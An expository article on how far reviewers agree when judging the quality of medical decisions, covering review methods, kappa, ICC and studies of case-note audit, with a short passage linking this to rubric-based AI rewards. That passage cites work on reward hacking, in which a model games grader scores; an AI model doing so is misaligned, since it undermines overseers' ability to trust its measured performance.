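# Agreement between reviewers judging the quality of decisions: free judgement, structured criteria and AI reward rubrics

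## How a past decision is reviewed

Retrospective review means judging after the event whether a decision was sound. In medicine, where researchers have studied the practice longest, a doctor or nurse usually reads the case notes (the patient's medical record) and gives an opinion on the care. Hospitals, regulators and courts act on these opinions, but clinicians who read the same notes often disagree. Te (2022), in a doctoral thesis on case-note review, describes the level of disagreement about overall quality of care as moderate to high and its sources as unknown.

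In an invented example, a woman of 78 with severe chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting obstruction of the airways, comes into hospital on a Saturday, short of breath. She gets steroids, antibiotics and inhaled drugs, and by Sunday afternoon she feels a little better. At ten that night a blood test shows carbon dioxide building up, a sign that her breathing is failing. The doctor on call could start ventilation through a mask or ask intensive care to see her. Instead the doctor continues the drugs and orders another blood test for six in the morning, but the patient dies at five.

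Two experienced physicians later read the notes separately. Neither misreads them, but they disagree about the care. A lung specialist calls it poor because the blood result showed that the patient needed mask ventilation that night, and with it she would probably have gone home. A geriatrician calls it acceptable because the rise was small, the patient was awake and talking, and many good doctors would have repeated the test before strapping a tight mask to her face. The geriatrician adds that her lungs were so damaged that she would probably have died within the week anyway.

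Each of these verdicts combines three questions: whether the decision to wait was appropriate given what the doctor knew at ten o'clock, whether the wait harmed the patient, and whether better care would have changed the result. The answer to one does not determine the answers to the others. If she had woken on Monday much improved, the wait would have done no harm, but the decision would have been just as wise or unwise. The geriatrician could agree that waiting was a mistake and made her last night more distressing, and still believe that she would have died even with better care. In another case, an antibiotic might cause a violent reaction in a patient whose allergy nobody could have known about, even though prescribing it was the right decision. A single overall grade does not show which of these questions the reviewers disagree about.

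Some researchers ask reviewers separate questions about each case. In *What's in a Number*, a study of nursing homes in the US veterans' health system, 11 trained clinicians reviewed 252 transfers of residents to emergency departments and hospitals. They judged whether the resident could safely have stayed at a lower level of care, how well staff had handled the acute change before the transfer, how well staff had worked to prevent such a decline, and how far better care might have reduced the need for transfers. A reviewer can then record that a transfer was right on the day, but that better care earlier might have made it unnecessary.

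The official English definition combines causation and avoidability in one verdict. Under the National Quality Board's *National Guidance on Learning from Deaths* (2017), a death is "due to a problem in care" if a recognised method of case-note review shows that it more likely than not resulted from problems in healthcare, and was therefore potentially avoidable. NHS England (2021) adds that the phrase is not a legal term and does not mean the same as "cause of death". The woman's death certificate, for example, would presumably name her lung disease whichever physician was right.

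### Three kinds of review

Methods of review differ mainly in how much of the standard is written down before the reviewer opens the notes. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005; first published in 1966) describes the two ends of this scale. At one end, the reviewer simply considers "whether you would have treated this particular patient in this particular fashion". At the other end, a complete system of rules covers every acceptable justification for a diagnosis or treatment. Most methods lie between the two, and their usual names refer to three regions of the scale.

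| | Implicit review | Structured implicit review | Explicit review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer is given | The case notes | The case notes and a form with set questions, usually with training | The case notes and a list of written criteria |
| What the reviewer does | Judges the care by personal standards | Judges set parts of the care in turn, then the whole, still by personal standards | Checks the notes against each criterion |
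| What the reviewer produces | An overall verdict | A grade for each part, often with written reasons, and an overall grade | The share of criteria met, or a weighted score |

The lung specialist and the geriatrician were doing implicit review. Britain's National Confidential Enquiry into Patient Outcome and Death (NCEPOD) currently uses this method too. Its reviewers grade care as good practice if it meets a standard they would accept from themselves, their trainees and their institution. They can judge a case whose details nobody foresaw, but the standard is unwritten and may differ between reviewers.

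In structured implicit review, experts still use their own judgement, but a form organises it. *Guidelines for Structured Implicit Review of the Quality of Hospital Care* (Rubin, Kahn and colleagues, 1990) provided a form for physicians reviewing hospital records, with guidelines for a training session beforehand. *Outpatient Care* (Broder, Oken and colleagues) later provided a similar form for care outside hospital. *A structured judgement method to enhance mortality case note review* (Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues, 2013) tested a version in 20 English hospitals. Physicians wrote short, sometimes blunt comments on admission, initial management and later management; one complained of a "pitiful dose" of a heart-failure drug. They scored each phase, and then the care overall, from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 6 (very best care).

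On such a form, the two physicians in the invented case might both give the woman's admission a 5. For Sunday night, the lung specialist might give a 1, which on this scale means a significant lapse with actual or potential harm to the patient, and the geriatrician a 4. They would still disagree, but anyone reading the forms could see where. The standard has hardly changed. On the sample form in the Royal College of Physicians' *Guidance for healthcare organisations* (2024), reviewers grade aspects of care such as the treatment plan, communication with colleagues and record keeping from very poor to excellent. They then give an overall verdict in NCEPOD's terms, which still depends on what they would accept from themselves.

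In explicit review, someone exercises judgement earlier, when choosing the criteria. For diabetes, Brook, McGlynn and Cleary (1996), in *Quality of Health Care*, give the examples of whether an ophthalmologist examined the patient's eyes that year and whether anyone examined the feet. A trained nurse or records technician can check the notes against the criteria and report the proportion met. Criteria can also branch, so that the required response depends on the patient's blood pressure, for example. Paul Lembcke, an early advocate whom Donabedian quotes, said of the method that "with a cookbook, anyone who can read can cook", but he left the final interpretation of the findings to physicians.

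A checklist for COPD might include steroids on admission, a prompt blood test, and mask ventilation once the acidity of the blood passes a stated threshold. Suppose the woman's result fell just short of that threshold. The lung specialist and the geriatrician would now tick the same boxes and give her care full marks. Their disagreement would disappear only because the list had no item for a tiring patient close to the threshold. According to *Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol comparing quality of care*, a plan for a study of weekend hospital admissions, criteria generally increase agreement between reviewers but are insensitive to finer aspects of care, and the choice of criteria can itself introduce bias.

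Adding up the items also requires someone to decide how much each is worth. Among the early scoring systems that Donabedian compared, Peterson and colleagues gave clinical records 2 points out of 107, while Daily and Morehead gave them 30 out of 100 without justification. Care can also be good in nearly every part and still fail the patient through one vital error, which may take only a few points off the total.

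### Judging the decision or its result

All three kinds of review can assess either the process of care (what the staff did) or its outcome (what became of the patient). The choice can greatly affect the result. In a study cited by Brook and colleagues, 2 per cent of patients were judged to have received adequate care by explicit review of process, and 63 per cent by implicit review of outcomes. They think the lower figure is probably right, because many patients recover without the care they needed. Most people with heart attacks, for example, would survive even if a hospital did nothing for them, so their survival doesn't show that their care was good.

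This argument seems right within limits, but the two methods differed both in what the reviewers looked at and in whether they had written criteria, so the gap does not measure the effect of either difference alone. The 2 per cent figure also depends on the criteria being correct, as Brook and colleagues state. A list padded with unnecessary tests would produce a low figure too.

There is better evidence that individual patients can die after good care and survive poor care. Hutchinson and colleagues compared the overall care scores of patients who died in hospital with those of patients who survived. Reviewers rated care below satisfactory for 21 of the 117 patients who died (18 per cent) and 290 of the 1,447 who survived (20 per cent), and the scores did not differ significantly between the groups. Only one physician reviewed each case, in their own hospital, so each score is a single opinion.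 Still, the reviewers evidently did not treat death as proof of bad care or survival as proof of good care.

Across large numbers of patients, the connection between the quality of care and its outcomes reappears. Brook and colleagues describe a national American study that used explicit process criteria to assess the care of 11,250 patients in 297 hospitals. After adjustment for how ill patients were on arrival, the hospitals in the lowest quarter for quality had about 5 to 6 more deaths per 100 admissions than those in the top quarter. Outcomes therefore reflect the quality of care, but detecting this takes many patients and careful adjustment for their condition. Donabedian regarded outcomes as the ultimate test of whether care works, but warned that other factors also influence them and that relevant results may take decades to appear. Whether to measure process or outcomes was long disputed;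 *Measuring the Quality of Medical Care*, written when the United States was introducing new bodies to regulate standards, called it a major unsettled issue.

For the woman with COPD, judging the process means judging the choice made at ten o'clock by the information available at the time. Both reviewers also know that she died at five, and this may influence their verdicts.

### Agreement and truth

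The Institute of Medicine's *Medicare* (1990), a report on assuring the quality of care for older Americans, defines reliability as the consistency of measurements when someone repeats them or different people make them. Inter-rater reliability is the agreement between different reviewers of the same case, and intra-rater reliability is the agreement between one reviewer's repeated judgements of a case. Researchers usually express both as a number, such as kappa or the intraclass correlation (ICC). Validity is the extent to which a method does what its users intend, which for a review of care means telling good decisions from bad ones.

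Reviewers can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose the hospital sends the woman's notes to ten more physicians, and all ten call the care poor because they think nobody offered her mask ventilation. Suppose also that the doctor on call did offer it. The woman refused because she had worn such a mask on an earlier admission and hated it, and the doctor was then called to another ward and never wrote the conversation down. All ten reviewers have mistaken a fault in the record keeping for a fault in the decision, and ten more would very likely do the same.

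Donabedian asked whether reviewers were rating the care or the record of it, a problem for every method that starts from the notes. He described a Michigan study whose investigators also interviewed the doctors in charge. In 12.6 per cent of cases, the interviews produced information important enough to change the assessment of whether the admission was necessary or its length appropriate. Interviews do not always solve this problem. Mildred Morehead, who had long experience of them, found that reviewers had to either accept a colleague's assurances or conclude that they were untrue.

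Researchers seldom have an independent record of the truth to check verdicts against, so they often use the opinion of the profession instead. *Profiling Quality of Care* takes as its reference point the rating a patient's care would receive if the full population of physician reviewers read the record. This is a sensible standard for measuring how well one reviewer's opinion represents everyone's, but it cannot show that everyone is right. Disagreement is more informative about correctness. The lung specialist and the geriatrician gave opposite answers on whether the woman would probably have lived, so at least one of them must be mistaken.

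### Why medicine has most of the evidence

Medicine has measured agreement between reviewers because so much in it depends on their verdicts. In the hospital peer review that the Institute of Medicine described, nurses screened charts for warning signs, such as an unplanned repair of an organ, and physicians then gave an implicit judgement on the cases that failed the screen. Between 14 and 30 per cent of cases failed, but only a fraction of those involved real quality problems, so the result depended mostly on the physicians' judgement. In malpractice cases, experts must say whether a doctor's care fell below an acceptable standard and whether it injured the patient. Hospital audits require similar verdicts on many cases. According to NHS England's *Learning from Deaths Programme* (2019), English hospital trusts must publish each year how many deaths they reviewed or investigated, and how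 many they judged more likely than not due to problems in healthcare.

The question now arises for AI because many of the decisions people want models to make have no answer key. Automatic checking works for mathematics and programming, but *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that it depends on a verifiable ground truth. Elsewhere, developers train models on scores that people or other models give by applying a rubric, a list of written and often weighted criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a form of explicit review in which a grader model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the weighted total becomes the reward that the model being trained is pushed to increase.

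## How agreement between reviewers is calculated

Suppose the lung specialist and the geriatrician review 200 more cases and judge whether the care in each was poor. Nurses have screened the notes and flagged 100 of the cases as worrying. The other 100 are routine admissions. The simplest measure of agreement is percent agreement, the share of cases on which both physicians give the same answer. In this invented example, it is 80 per cent for each set.

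| | Flagged cases | Routine cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both physicians call the care poor | 40 | 2 |
| Only the lung specialist does | 10 | 10 |
| Only the geriatrician does | 10 | 10 |
| Neither does | 40 | 78 |
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 79% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Percent agreement can be high even when one reviewer pays no attention to the cases. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* gives an artificial example in which one observer answers "yes" for 20 of 100 subjects and another answers "no" for all of them. The two observers agree on 80% of the subjects.

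### Kappa

Kappa removes the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the most it could have been. In Cohen's kappa, the usual version, expected agreement depends on how often each reviewer gives each answer. Each physician calls 50 of the 100 flagged cases poor. If both answered at random at that rate, they would agree on "poor" in 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 of cases and on "acceptable" in another 0.25, so expected agreement is 0.50. With observed agreement of 0.80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

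Each physician rates only 12% of the routine cases as poor. If both answered at random at that rate, they would agree on 0.12 × 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.789 of the cases. Their observed agreement is 0.80, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789) = 0.05.

In *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement*, Uebersax (1987) objects to kappa partly because real reviewers do not answer at random. Guessing would produce a kappa of zero, but once it is clear that reviewers are not guessing, the size of kappa is hard to interpret.

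Researchers can also choose how to define chance agreement. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, describe three common definitions. Under one, every reviewer is assumed to toss a fair coin, which fixes expected agreement at 0.50. Kappa then equals twice the observed agreement minus one, or 0.60 for both sets of cases here. This version is only percent agreement on a different scale, although some researchers report it as a correction for rare findings.

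### Why rare faults lower kappa

When nearly all care is acceptable, two reviewers will agree on most cases because both pass most cases. Expected chance agreement is then so high that a few disagreements can make kappa low. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from veterinary medicine, in which two examiners judged whether the left eyes of 60 dogs were healthy enough for breeding. They agreed on 88 per cent, but nearly all the eyes passed and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers altered the data so that about half the eyes passed but the number of disagreements stayed the same, kappa rose to 0.77. Published comparisons of case-note reviewers show a similar association between kappa and how common poor care is.

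The low figure reflects real disagreement about which routine cases were poor. The lung specialist calls 12 routine cases poor, and the geriatrician agrees about two of them, or 17 per cent. That is hardly more than the 12 per cent of all routine cases that the geriatrician calls poor. Vanbelle and colleagues explain how to calculate agreement separately for positive and negative answers. For the routine cases, it is 17 per cent on poor care and 89 per cent on acceptable care. A hospital looking for poor care needs the first figure, which the overall agreement of 80 per cent does not show.

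Are the physicians worse judges of the routine cases, then? The table alone cannot settle this, because the answer depends on how reviewers arrive at their verdicts. In the University of York's derivation, each case is truly positive or truly negative, and every reviewer has the same probability q of being right about any case. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is q² + (1 − q)², however common the fault is. If p is the true proportion of poor care, kappa is:

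κ = p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)² + p(1 − p)]

Reviewers who are right 88.7 per cent of the time will agree on 80 per cent of cases. The formula gives a kappa of 0.60 if half the cases are truly poor, and 0.05 if slightly fewer than 1 in 100 are. The model reproduces both columns of the table. In the model, the physicians are equally accurate in both sets, although about 11 of the 12 routine cases that each physician calls poor are not truly poor.

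The University of York calls the assumption behind this derivation very strong. It seems particularly doubtful for quality of care, which comes in degrees, because the worst lapses are presumably easier to recognise than marginal ones.

### Tetrachoric correlation

Tetrachoric correlation assumes that each reviewer places a case on a continuous scale of how bad the care seems, and answers "poor" when the case passes a personal threshold. Only the verdicts are visible, so the correlation between the two reviewers' hidden scales is estimated in two steps. First, the share of cases that each reviewer calls poor gives that reviewer's threshold. On a normal curve, a reviewer who calls 12 per cent poor has a threshold about 1.17 standard deviations above the average. A computer then searches for the correlation between the two scales that best reproduces the counts in the table. The University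 of Virginia Library's *Understanding Polychoric Correlation* works through both steps for a version with more categories.

This gives 0.81 for the flagged cases and 0.13 for the routine ones, so on this account the physicians judge the routine cases very differently from each other. If the correlation had stayed at 0.81 and each physician had called 12 per cent of cases poor, they would have agreed on about 90 per cent of cases and kappa would have been 0.54. The rarity of poor ratings alone would therefore explain only a small part of kappa's fall from 0.60 to 0.05. The same two columns can come from equally accurate reviewers or from reviewers who hardly agree about how bad the care was. This supports Uebersax's argument that kappa has no clear meaning without a model of how people decide.

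The main advantage of tetrachoric correlation is that it ignores differences in where reviewers draw the line. Hutchinson (1993) points out in *Kappa muddles together two sources of disagreement* that these differences lower kappa, just as every other kind of disagreement does. In a hypothetical example from Vanbelle and colleagues, obstetricians classify 20 traces of babies' heart rates as normal or abnormal. One obstetrician calls six abnormal, and another calls the same six abnormal and three more. Kappa is 0.69, but the tetrachoric correlation would be 1 because a difference in thresholds can explain all three disagreements.

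This may not reassure a doctor under review, since the threshold decides whether the verdict is "poor". The method also assumes that the hidden scales follow a normal distribution, and Statistics How To's *Tetrachoric Correlation* warns that nobody can test this with only two variables. When faults are rare, a few cases can also change the estimate substantially. If the physicians had agreed that four routine cases were poor instead of two, with eight disagreements each way, the correlation would have risen from 0.13 to about 0.47.

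### Grades and larger groups of reviewers

In many reviews, reviewers give a grade instead of a yes or no. Ordinary kappa counts grades of 5 and 6 as a complete disagreement, just like grades of 1 and 6. Weighted kappa gives larger gaps a larger penalty, but someone has to choose the penalties. In a University of York example, a general practitioner and a health visitor rated patients' physical health on a four-point scale. Kappa was 0.13 without weights, 0.23 when the penalty grew in proportion to the gap, and 0.35 when it grew with the square of the gap.

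With more than two reviewers, the usual method is to combine the results for every pair. The full heart-trace example has five obstetricians. Four of them call between six and nine traces abnormal, and the fifth calls 12 abnormal. On average, a pair agrees on 73 per cent of traces, and kappa is 0.45. Without the fifth obstetrician, agreement rises to 88 per cent and kappa to 0.75. Much of the disagreement therefore came from one person's readiness to call traces abnormal, but a reader who saw only the 0.45 might conclude that the traces were hard to read.

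### Splitting the variation in ratings

A better way to separate these sources is to have several reviewers rate the same cases and divide up the variation in their ratings. Each rating is treated as a sum:

rating = overall average + case effect + reviewer severity + residual

Suppose reviewers estimate the chance, from 0 to 100, that better care would have saved each patient, and the average over all cases and reviewers is 15. If every qualified physician read the notes of the woman with COPD, their average would be 30, so her case effect is +15. The lung specialist tends to rate 5 points above other reviewers, so the predicted rating is 15 + 15 + 5 = 35. The specialist gives 60, which leaves a residual of +25.

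If the three effects are independent, their variances add up to the total variance of the ratings. Two different reviewers of the same case have only the case effect in common, since each has a separate severity and a separate residual. The correlation between their ratings is therefore the share of the total variance that comes from the cases, which is the intraclass correlation:

ICC = case variance / (case variance + reviewer variance + residual variance)

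*Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) attributes 27 per cent of the variance in ratings of British deaths on a five-point scale to differences between cases, 14 per cent to differences between reviewers and 58 per cent to the residual. The calculations below round these shares to 25, 15 and 60 out of 100, so the ICC is 0.25.

Some versions of the ICC leave out reviewer severity. This works when the same reviewers read every case and only the ranking matters, because a severe reviewer lowers every rating by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. The ICC is then 25 / 85 = 0.29. Severity has to be included when different doctors' cases go to different reviewers, because a doctor may get lower ratings just from being assigned a severe reviewer.

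*Estimating rater agreement in 2x2 tables* (1993) proved that Cohen's kappa and three similar measures can be interpreted as intraclass correlations (ICCs). If "poor" counts as 1 and "acceptable" as 0 in the first table, kappa equals the covariance between the two physicians' answers divided by the variance of each physician's answers. Among the flagged cases, the covariance is 0.40 − 0.50² = 0.15 and the variance is 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25, so kappa is 0.60. Among the routine cases, the covariance is 0.02 − 0.12² = 0.0056 and the variance is 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056, so kappa is 0.05.

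Both measures therefore depend on the cases as well as the reviewers. If the hospital sent out very similar cases, so that the case variance fell from 25 to 8 while the reviewers stayed the same, the ICC would fall to 8 / 83, or about 0.10. *Profiling Quality of Care* found much larger true differences between cases, and so more reliable reviews, for medical conditions with strong evidence about the right treatment. For COPD and acute illness, where the evidence was weaker, reviewer severity accounted for a relatively large part of the variation in reviews.

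A precise estimate of the ICC also requires many reviews. *Inter-rater reliability of the neonatal adverse event severity scale*, a study of adverse events in newborn babies, calculated how precise its estimate would be with four reviews of each of 60 cases, or 240 reviews in total. If the true ICC was 0.3, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be 0.28 wide, from roughly 0.16 to 0.44.

### What the residual contains

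The residual is the largest share in this example, and it has two possible sources. The lung specialist may have been careless or tired that day, and might give the same notes a 40 next month. Or they may believe that patients like this one need mask ventilation early, and would give 60 every time. Statisticians call the second source an interaction between reviewer and case. Unlike severity, it applies only to particular cases, so the same specialist might be lenient about a missed fracture.

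If each reviewer rates a case only once, the ratings can't show how much of the residual is inconsistency and how much is settled opinion. A reviewer's own repeated ratings would correlate at only 0.40, the combined share of case and severity, if the residual were entirely inconsistency, and would be identical if it were entirely settled opinion. Agreement between different reviewers would be 0.25 either way. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues had no repeated ratings, so they could not divide their residual.

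Having reviewers score the same cases twice separates inconsistency from settled opinion, as long as they do not remember their first answers. The case, the reviewer's severity and the reviewer's settled opinion of the case are the same both times, so only inconsistency can make the two scores differ. Suppose the difference between first and second scores has a variance of 80. Each score contributes half of that, so inconsistency accounts for 40 of the 60 points of residual variance and settled opinion for the other 20. Intra-rater reliability is then (25 + 15 + 20) / 100 = 0.60, compared with an inter-rater reliability of 0.25.

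### Averaging several reviews

If several independent reviewers rate a case and someone averages their ratings, the case effect stays the same size but the rest partly cancels out. With k reviewers, the reviewer and residual variances both shrink to 1/k of their former size. In the example, the reliability of the average is 25 / (25 + 75/k). Writing R for the reliability of a single review turns this into the Spearman–Brown formula:

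R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

According to *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, many textbooks present the formula as a way to predict how reliable a test would become if its length changed. For reviews, the length is the number of reviewers. Starting from R = 0.25, two reviewers give 0.40, three give 0.50 and six give 0.67. With 12 the calculation is:

R₁₂ = (12 × 0.25) / (1 + 11 × 0.25) = 3 / 3.75 = 0.80

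Raising reliability from 0.80 to 0.90 would take 15 more reviewers, for a total of 27. Making each review more reliable can greatly reduce the number needed. If a single review had a reliability of 0.50, four reviewers would be enough to reach 0.80.

The prediction assumes that the extra reviewers are as good as the first ones and judge independently. Twelve physicians who discuss the case before rating it do not provide 12 independent opinions. Extra suitable reviewers may also not exist. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the example of children's aggressiveness being rated by trained students or by the children's parents. A researcher could add more students but not more parents. Reviews of a very rare operation might have the same problem if only a handful of surgeons know enough to judge it. Averaging also cannot remove a mistake that all the reviewers share, such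 as the belief that nobody offered the woman a mask.

### Comparing hospitals and judging one case

A single review with a reliability of 0.25 is weak evidence about one case. Suppose a reviewer picked at random rates a death at 60 when the average rating is 15. The best estimate of the average rating all reviewers would give that death is about 26, a quarter of the way from 15 to 60. Most of the 45-point gap probably reflects the choice of reviewer and residual variation. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues calculate that a decision about one death needs 12 reviews to reach a reliability of 0.8.

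Hospitals are easier to compare than individual cases because each hospital's average covers many patients. Suppose that 2 of the 25 points of case variance come from differences between hospitals, and the other 23 from differences between patients in the same hospital. If each hospital submits 200 cases, and reviewers from a large pool read them in random order, with one reading per case, the 98 points of variance unrelated to the hospital shrink to 98 / 200, or 0.49, in its average. The reliability of the hospital average is then 2 / 2.49, or 0.80, although the reliability of a single verdict is still only 0.25.

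The reliability of a comparison between hospitals depends heavily on who reads the cases. If each hospital used a single reviewer of its own, that reviewer's severity would affect all 200 ratings and would not average out. Reliability would drop to about 0.11, and a hospital with a harsh reviewer would look worse than a hospital with poor care and a lenient reviewer. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues therefore argue that a national programme should distribute cases among reviewers more or less at random and not rely only on reviewers from the hospital that supplied them.

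### Labels such as "moderate"

Many studies describe their kappa values with words such as "moderate" or "good". On one widely used scale, values up to 0.20 are poor, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 good and anything higher very good. This is the University of York's slight adaptation of a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. The boundaries are a convention, and other writers use different ones. Kowalska and colleagues note that their kappa of 0.18 is "slight" on the original Landis and Koch scale and "poor" on two others.

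Labels such as "fair" and "poor" also hide the fact that kappa depends on the cases as well as the reviewers. In one of Uebersax's models, diagnosticians correctly classify 80 per cent of patients who have a disorder and 80 per cent of those who do not. Their kappa is 0.36 when half the patients have the disorder and 0.17 when one in ten does, so the same accuracy would be labelled "fair" in one clinic and "poor" in another. Uebersax warns that a researcher who relied on such labels might discard a useful procedure. Small samples make the labels less certain still. The kappa of 0.45 for the five obstetricians has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.67, which runs from "fair" to "good".

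The University of York treats its scale only as a guide, because the agreement needed depends on how the assessment will be used. A reliability of 0.25 counts as "fair" on that scale, whether a hospital is comparing its average over 200 cases with other hospitals' averages or deciding whether to discipline a doctor over a single case.

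## Agreement on the overall quality of care

Physicians who separately rate the quality of the same patient's care agree more often than they would by chance, but not by much. In a 1992 meta-analysis, Goldman found an average weighted kappa of 0.31. If two physicians each rated half the cases poor and the other half acceptable, a kappa of 0.31 would mean that they agreed on about 66 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*, a 2019 paper on checking medical reports about people's capacity to work, still relied on Goldman's estimate.

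*Inter-rater reliability of case-note audit* (Lilford, Edwards and colleagues, 2007), that paper's other source, was a broader review of 26 papers in which two or three raters had judged the quality of care independently. Some papers measured reliability more than once, so there were 66 comparisons. Mean kappas ranged from 0.32 to 0.70. Since these are averages, the individual comparisons must have varied at least as much.

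The range is wide partly because the reviewers were doing different kinds of review. Agreement was higher when they applied explicit criteria rather than their own standards, and when they looked at outcomes, including harm from treatment, rather than errors in the process of care. Reviewers who use their own standards to judge whether a doctor acted well have neither advantage, so the lower part of the range is probably the better guide to reviews like those of the lung specialist and the geriatrician. Some of the difference between types of review may also come from the cases, because kappa was higher when poor care was more common.

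Lilford and colleagues warn that publication bias may have inflated these figures, so even the low end may be too high. A team that has spent years developing a review form, for example, has little reason to publish a study in which its reviewers could not agree.

### Process and outcome

Reviewers also agree more about outcomes than about process within single studies. In *Peer review of the quality of care* (1997), geriatricians and geriatric nurse practitioners reviewed the records of 313 frail older people at eight American sites. Two reviewers read each of 180 records, and one reviewer read each of the rest. They judged the process and outcomes of each patient's care overall and for each of eight conditions, such as arthritis. Five of the outcome measures had a reliability above 0.40, but none of the process measures did.

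The study traced the poor results for process to three causes. Reviewers could not tell well-managed patients from badly managed ones. Individual reviewers were consistently harsh or lenient. Doctors and nurse practitioners also differed systematically, so a patient's rating depended partly on the reviewer's profession.

Camacho and Rubin (1996) found a similar pattern among cardiologists in *Reliability of medical audit in quality assessment of medical care*. Two cardiologists independently reviewed each of 423 records from an American teaching hospital, all for patients who had had a heart attack, a bypass operation or angioplasty (widening a blocked artery with a balloon). Kappas for the most important questions ranged from 0.2 to 0.6, and were highest for whether the patient had been injured and lowest for whether the care was substandard.

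The conditions were unusually favourable. The reviewers were specialists in the field and used the structured form that Rubin, Kahn and colleagues published in 1990. They had trained together on what each grade meant, with "standard" meaning just acceptable care and "extremely below standard" meaning malpractice. The sample also included extra records that had failed the hospital's routine screening, so it should have contained more poor care than the records of an ordinary ward.

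Reviewers agree more about injuries because injuries leave evidence in the patient's record. Bleeding after an operation shows up in blood tests and nursing notes, but a reviewer who asks whether the surgeon should have operated has to imagine what a good surgeon would have done. Judging a decision means answering this second kind of question, where reviewers agree less.

### Illnesses with stronger evidence

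Agreement also depends on the illness. In *Profiling Quality of Care*, 12 reviewers did 496 reviews of 70 patient records from 26 clinical sites in the US veterans' health system. Each record covered a year of treatment, in and out of hospital. For diabetes and high blood pressure, where there is good evidence about what doctors should do, a single review had a reliability of 0.46. For COPD and various acute illnesses, it was between 0.16 and 0.26, similar to most earlier estimates for hospital care.

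By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging five reviews would give a reliability of 0.80 for diabetes or high blood pressure. Reaching the same reliability for the other illnesses would require averaging between 12 and 21.

Reliability was higher for diabetes because the true differences between patients were larger, not because the reviewers were more consistent. In the earlier example, the case variance was 25 and all other variance totalled 75. If the other variance stayed at 75, the case variance would have to rise to about 64 to give a reliability of 0.46.

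These differences probably arise partly because physicians agree on the evidence more for some conditions than for others. Most physicians know that someone should check a diabetic patient's eyes and feet, so nearly all reviewers will give a low rating when a patient gets neither check. Physicians agree less about what separates good COPD care from bad. One reviewer may see poor care where another sees reasonable caution, so when many reviewers rate the patients, the patients' average ratings end up close together. The woman who died on Sunday night is one of these harder cases to judge.

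### A large test in English hospitals

The largest recent test found a weighted kappa of 0.105, well below the older range. *Changes in weekend and weekday care quality of emergency medical admissions* (Bion, Aldridge and colleagues, 2020) tested whether hospital care was worse at weekends and found that it was not. Its 79 reviewers, all senior hospital doctors, read the notes of 4,000 emergency admissions to 20 English hospital trusts. After a half-day training session, each doctor rated how far each patient had received best practice care, on a five-point scale from "completely" to "not at all". A second doctor, chosen at random, reviewed each of 800 records, and the kappa covers the 793 with two usable ratings.

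The English doctors were not necessarily worse judges than the physicians in Goldman's studies, because the cases they reviewed differed little in quality, which left them few differences to agree on. The researchers picked the admissions at random, and half of the patients stayed for two days or less. Reviewers said that 81 per cent had received best practice care completely or substantially, and fewer than 3 per cent had received very little of it or none. But most hospital care is like this, and a single review of an ordinary admission is evidently a poor guide to how a second reviewer would rate it.

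Bion and colleagues were interested in trusts rather than individual patients. Using the Spearman–Brown formula, they estimated that the average of 50 reviews would have a reliability of 0.854. This seems too optimistic, because the formula describes 50 reviews of one record, whereas these were reviews of 50 different patients. It would give the right answer for a trust only if all its patients had received equally good care.

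A better estimate in the study is based on how widely the trusts' results were spread and how precise each result was. With 200 patients from each trust, about 70 per cent of the variation between trusts reflected real differences, which is good enough for a rough comparison.

It is less clear what the comparison measures. The reviewers also counted errors in each patient's care, but the correlation between higher error rates and worse quality ratings across trusts was only 0.17. Two trusts with the lowest error rates were among the bottom three for quality. If both scores measured the same thing with this much noise, the correlation should have been nearly 0.7. With only 20 trusts the estimate is imprecise, but it gives little reason to treat the two scores as interchangeable.

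### Medicare's reviewers

Low agreement matters in practice when someone acts on the verdicts. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, used peer review organisations to audit hospital care. Researchers tested one state's organisation on hospital stays from 1985 to 1987. They took 62 records that had passed its initial screen and 50 in which its physicians had confirmed quality problems. Five internists rated each record on a structured form without knowing the organisation's verdict, and five surgeons also rated the surgical cases. The researchers used the average rating to decide whether the care was below standard.

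The organisation had found quality problems in 6.3 per cent of the records it audited, whereas the panel's ratings implied that 18 per cent were below standard. The difference was uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 1 to 23 percentage points). The organisation passed 95 per cent of the records that the panel considered acceptable, but it caught only 11 per cent of those that the panel considered substandard. For 1,000 audited records, these percentages work out roughly as follows.

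| | Panel: below standard | Panel: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation: quality problem | 20 | 41 | 61 |
| Organisation: no problem | 160 | 779 | 939 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The organisation and the panel agreed on 80 per cent of the records, yet kappa was 0.08. When the organisation reported a problem, the panel agreed about one time in three. Records picked at random would have shown substandard care 18 per cent of the time.

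The panel considered two thirds of the problems the organisation reported acceptable, so the organisation was not simply using a higher threshold and reporting only the worst care. If it had been, it would have reported few problems, and the panel would have agreed with nearly all of them.

Most of the missed cases never reached a physician, because the initial screen passed about two thirds of the substandard records (120 of the 180 in the table). The organisation's physicians reviewed the other 60 and confirmed only 20 as substandard. Better screening would have helped, but the physicians would still have disagreed with the panel about most of the substandard cases they saw.

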